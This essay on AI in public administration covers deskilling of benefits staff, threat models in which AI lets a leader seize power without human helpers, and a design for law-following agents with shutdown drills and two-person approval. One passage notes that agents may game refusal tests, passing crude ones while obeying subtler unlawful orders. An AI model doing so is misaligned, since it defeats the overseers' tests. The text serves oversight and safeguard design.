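In practice, an office can stop using an AI system only while it has people who can do the work without it. A court can order the benefits office to switch off the system that flags fraud, and the minister can do so in an afternoon, but both will hesitate if the office would then stop processing claims.

Capable staff also limit what leaders can do with the state. Suppose a minister wants to stop payments to everyone who signed a petition against her. She needs officials to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse or call a journalist. Software that follows her every instruction would stop the payments.

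### What an office loses with its experienced staff

*AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) retells a case from Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*. Career caseworkers in Indiana had handled applications for Medicaid and food assistance in face-to-face interviews. When the state modernised the process, applicants had to enter their details online or by phone and fax in their documents. New call-centre employees were too inexperienced to answer the questions they got, and they couldn't keep the millions of pages they received in order. Refusals rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

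The Indiana case predates modern AI, and the state changed several things at once, so the 50% doesn't measure the effect of lost skills alone. But the new process wore out the people who knew how to repair it, and the same could happen in any office that automates in a hurry.

Skills can also fade while everyone is still employed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for when people stop investing in a skill because they expect a machine to take over the task. A benefits office might end its training in claims assessment the year it signs a contract for an AI system. Ten years later, perhaps only the oldest staff can work out a fruit picker's income by hand.

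Hiring is a slow way to get those skills back. Shorey reports that American state and local governments had twice as many vacancies as new hires in November 2023. Vacancies are also one reason offices automate, and the same shortage of staff makes it hard for them to give up the system later.

### Seizing power without helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power, because loyal systems would remove its need for human cooperation. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, applies the argument to an elected leader who wants to become a dictator. He needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse to help. Workers outside government can also resist, which makes the country less worth seizing. If he can replace enough of these people with AI systems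 that serve only him, he no longer needs their consent.

Every ruler so far has needed people to carry out orders, which supports the first step. The evidence on whether those people refuse unlawful orders is mixed. Australian officials processed Robodebt notices for years, and Dutch officials demanded ruinous repayments from parents, though one of their legal advisers objected in writing.

Even a small chance of refusal matters when an order needs many people. Suppose each official has a 1% chance of refusing publicly. If the order needs 300 officials, the chance that at least one does so is

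1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If it needs only ten, the chance is about 10%. The calculation assumes that officials decide independently, which they don't. An official who sees 50 colleagues obey will probably obey too, though one refusal can encourage others to refuse.

The claim that AI could replace enough of these people is a forecast. In 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues considered existing agents too unreliable to be their main concern, so they wrote about future agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such agents could cut off benefits, open tax records and fly military drones. A coup would probably still need some people on the streets, but fewer than it would without these agents.

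### A state that needs its people less

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them, and AI could end that dependence even while elections continue. Some steps in this argument are better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| States have depended on citizens for taxes, work and military service | Historical record |
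| This dependence pushed states to serve citizens better | Historical research, though other causes are hard to rule out |
| AI will do much of the work and generate much of the tax revenue | Forecast |
| States that depend less on citizens will serve them less | Comparison with oil states |
| Citizens won't stop this in time | Forecast, which critics dispute |

The paper bases its second step on Charles Tilly's study of how European states formed. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. The paper bases its fourth step on "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

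Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one, and has kept taxing its citizens. Outside income may therefore do more to prevent democracy from developing than to destroy it where it already exists, which would make the comparison less alarming for established democracies.

The same dependence complicates an obvious remedy for lost wages, taxing AI profits and paying the money out as benefits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this gives the state economic leverage over people who once had leverage over it. Most of the population might live on these payments, so an error or a threat from a benefits office would matter far more.

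Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios are technologically deterministic. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as public opposition. Given how people have responded to earlier technologies, he finds it implausible that societies would slide towards disaster without a serious fight. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

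Kulveit and colleagues consider ways governments could resist, such as requiring human oversight or taxing AI more heavily, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that give up the economic gains may fall behind those that don't. Their disagreement with Jedlička is therefore largely about whether opposition would come early enough and last. Jedlička's objection is convincing for a state that still needs its workers and soldiers, since they can strike or disobey, but weaker for one that has already learned to do without them. Keeping people in essential jobs preserves their leverage, and a government can value that without accepting the whole forecast.

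### The American civil service since 2025

The United States has been cutting its federal workforce while telling agencies to adopt AI faster. In February 2025, as Caputo reports, President Trump ordered agency heads to prepare large-scale staff cuts. In March he ordered seven government bodies to shrink to the minimum the law requires. A February 2026 rule created a category of career posts called Schedule Policy/Career. The government can dismiss people in these posts at will, without the usual procedures and appeals. A presidential order put the rule into effect in June.

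The administration argues that elected leaders should control the bureaucracy, and the aim stated in the rule's title is better "Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness". This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not a career official, and an official who stalls a lawful policy overrides their choice.

Caputo objects to this loss of expertise, as he does to the Supreme Court's rulings. He cites research that finds a correlation between agencies' independence and their capability, though that doesn't establish which causes the other.

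At-will dismissal also weakens officials as a check on unlawful orders. An official who can't make the government justify her dismissal through an appeal risks her salary whenever she refuses an order. If the government doesn't have to prove its reason for firing her, outsiders also can't easily tell whether she blocked a lawful policy or refused an unlawful order. American civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that its extent is unclear.

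The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk unofficially led, intended to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules (Schneier and Sanders, 2025, *AI in Government*). Politicians in Ohio, Virginia and Congress have proposed similar projects. Schneier and Sanders think AI is well suited to finding outdated or duplicate provisions, a job that people have done in Ireland. But they object that the American projects openly aim at deregulation, so nobody should treat the tool as a neutral analyst.

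An elected government may reasonably want fewer rules, but it needs staff to check what the tool proposes. If a lawyer takes two hours to work out what a rule does and who relies on it, checking 100,000 rules takes 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 133 lawyers. An agency that has dismissed its lawyers has to trust the tool's list. Schneier and Sanders add that for months it wasn't clear who was in charge of DOGE, so Congress couldn't be sure whom to ask about a mistake.

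It is uncertain how far the administration wants to replace people. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an unnamed American official who told the Washington Post in February 2025 that DOGE's goal was "replacing the human workforce with machines", but this is one observer's interpretation. By September, Schneier and Sanders could find few successful examples of automation, which suggests that the government had cut staff faster than it had automated their work.

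### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building some of the civil servant's power to refuse into the software. A "law-following AI" serves its user but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its user into trouble. They want legislation to require AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government to follow at least the core of constitutional and criminal law.

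Officials who break the law may go to prison or lose their reputation. These threats do not deter an AI agent, and legal immunities often protect the officials who use it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that the more than forty scholars who met that August disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI agents. Few of them disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

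The proposal is more democratic than relying on a supplier's ethical limits, because elected legislatures make the laws and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. It is also more feasible than it once was, because current models can read statutes in ordinary language. Older proposals relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code.

A prison example shows why refusal beforehand can matter more than a lawsuit afterwards. A warden wants to punish a prisoner for disrespect, so he forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to withhold the prisoner's medicine. The prisoner calls his lawyer, who can't call back until the next day, and by then the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. O'Keefe and colleagues use the case to show what is at stake when AI agents replace prison officials. It also shows a limit of their proposal, because an agent that knew the law perfectly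 would still withhold the medicine if it accepted the forged note. The minister could mislead an agent in the same way by labeling her list of petition signers "confirmed fraud".

The office also has to test whether an agent will refuse unlawful orders. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that agents tend to game measurements through shortcuts that appear to meet a goal, so an agent might refuse crude test orders but carry out subtler real ones. The office could plant realistic unlawful orders among ordinary ones in a copy of the system that can't affect payments, much as it plants false flags to test its reviewers. Passing would be good evidence that the agent refuses orders like those in the test, and weaker evidence that it refuses others.

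Some harmful orders may be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may not cover actions that become harmful only at a machine's speed or scale. An official who looks at one claimant's public photographs does little damage, but an agent that searches a million claimants' photographs every night creates a surveillance system, even if each search is lawful. A law-following agent would have no reason to refuse unless the law changed.

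### Who decides what the law requires

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. Also, 300 copies of one model will probably all make the same mistake about an unclear clause, whereas 300 officials will read it in different ways.

They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, because that ties its behaviour to an existing human authority. The prediction would have to exclude improper ways of winning, such as hiding evidence, bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon. The larger difficulty is that many rules binding a government never come before a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

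In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If AI agents meant to check the president's orders followed these interpretations, the president could change the rules they applied. If the agents ignored them, software would be overruling an elected president on questions no court had settled.

Giving judges the final decision also concentrates power, because one district judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent with a single ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such disputes first. A random panel is harder to capture, and no single judge's philosophy would govern every agent.

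The agent needs a default while the panel decides, and in the benefits office it should keep paying. If the minister orders it to stop 1,000 payments of €600 a month and the panel takes two weeks, paying in the meantime costs about €300,000. The office can try to recover that money if the order turns out to be lawful. If the order is unlawful, the delay keeps 1,000 people from losing their income.

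The proposal's supporters acknowledge that the requirement could slow the government's adoption of useful AI, and call this perhaps the most significant objection. They are optimistic that careful design can address it, but haven't yet produced that design. The benefits office could reasonably start with the few orders that could do the most damage, such as stopping many people's payments at once.

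### Sixty people and a million claims

The office can test whether it is able to switch its system off. If an official needs 30 minutes to process a claim by hand, a million claims take 500,000 hours. At 1,500 hours a year each, the office needs

500,000 / 1,500 ≈ 333 officials.

If only 60 remain, they have 90,000 hours and can process 180,000 claims, or 18%. The other 82% of claimants have to wait.

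Employing 333 people as a precaution would cost about €20 million a year at €60,000 each and remove most of the benefit of automation. A smaller number may be enough if the office decides in advance whom to serve first. If 15% of claimants have no savings or other income, 50 officials could process all their claims, as long as they could identify these claimants quickly.

The office could also pay provisionally after a ten-minute check and complete the full check later. The 60 officials could then cover 54% of claims. In a month without the system, they would approve about 45,000 claims, of which about 450 would be fraudulent if the short check caught no fraud. If those 450 claims were each paid for two months before a full check, the office would lose €540,000. That seems a fair price for paying more than 44,000 honest people on time.

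The office can draw 43 of the 60 from staff it already needs: 13 to review flags, 19 to investigate the upheld ones and 11 to check the AI agent's work. New flags and batches stop when the system does, so these 43 people could switch to claims, although their open investigations would have to wait. The office would need only 17 more officials, costing about €1 million a year, or €1 per claim. Parliament should set the minimum in law or in the budget, because the system will make the 17 look unnecessary to a manager who needs savings.

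### Practising without the system

The figure of 60 is based on staff still working at full speed. If lack of practice raises the time per claim from 30 minutes to 45, the same people can process only 12% of claims, and processing all of them would take 500 officials.

Each of the 60 officials could spend one day a month processing 12 randomly chosen claims by hand, without seeing the system's output. That would cover 8,640 claims a year and take the time of about three officials. The system would process the same claims separately, and investigators would look into any disagreement. The office would learn whether its staff were getting slower or less accurate, and it might also find system mistakes that nobody had noticed.

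The office should also rehearse a shutdown, because practice on single claims doesn't show whether it can function as a whole. It could start with one town, then switch the system off everywhere for one working day twice a year. Staff would have to open files, calculate benefits, make payments and send letters without help from the supplier. They might discover that the payment software accepts instructions only from the AI agent, or that nobody has the password for the old records.

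On such a day about 4,000 claims arrive, the 60 officials process 720, and 3,280 are left over. If the system can handle 10% more than its normal load, it clears them in just over eight working days. After a real shutdown of four weeks, the backlog of 65,600 claims would take 164 working days to clear. The office therefore needs a plan for the recovery as well as the shutdown, which could include borrowing trained staff from other agencies. It should give parliament the results of each rehearsal, including the share of claims it processed and what went wrong.

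### Two approvals for every instruction

Sixty skilled officials can keep the office running, but they can't refuse an unlawful order that never reaches them. If the minister can tell the AI agent directly to stop someone's payments, the officials may learn about it only when the claimant calls.

The agent should therefore accept a new instruction only after two people have approved it. The minister's department could propose the change, and a legal officer could approve or reject it on legal grounds alone. Parliament could appoint the officer, because the second approval means little if both people depend on the minister for their jobs. If the officer could reject a policy because she disliked it, she would have a veto that voters never gave her. She should therefore have to give her legal reasons in writing, and the minister should be able to take the dispute to court quickly.

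Two approvals also make the agent's task easier, because checking that both are present takes none of the legal judgement needed to decide whether an order is constitutional. The system should automatically send a copy of every instruction to the national audit office, so that the two officials can't agree on a secret change.

Emergencies need an exception. After a flood, the minister should be able to order extra payments while acting alone, but the instruction should lapse after 72 hours unless the legal officer approves it. The exception should not cover cuts to payments.

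Stopping the agent should be easier than changing its instructions. Either person should be able to stop it alone, but restarting it should take both. Any official who receives an order she believes is unlawful should be able to ask for it in writing and send it to the legal officer. While the legal officer decides, the official should keep her job and pay, and the claimants should keep receiving their payments.
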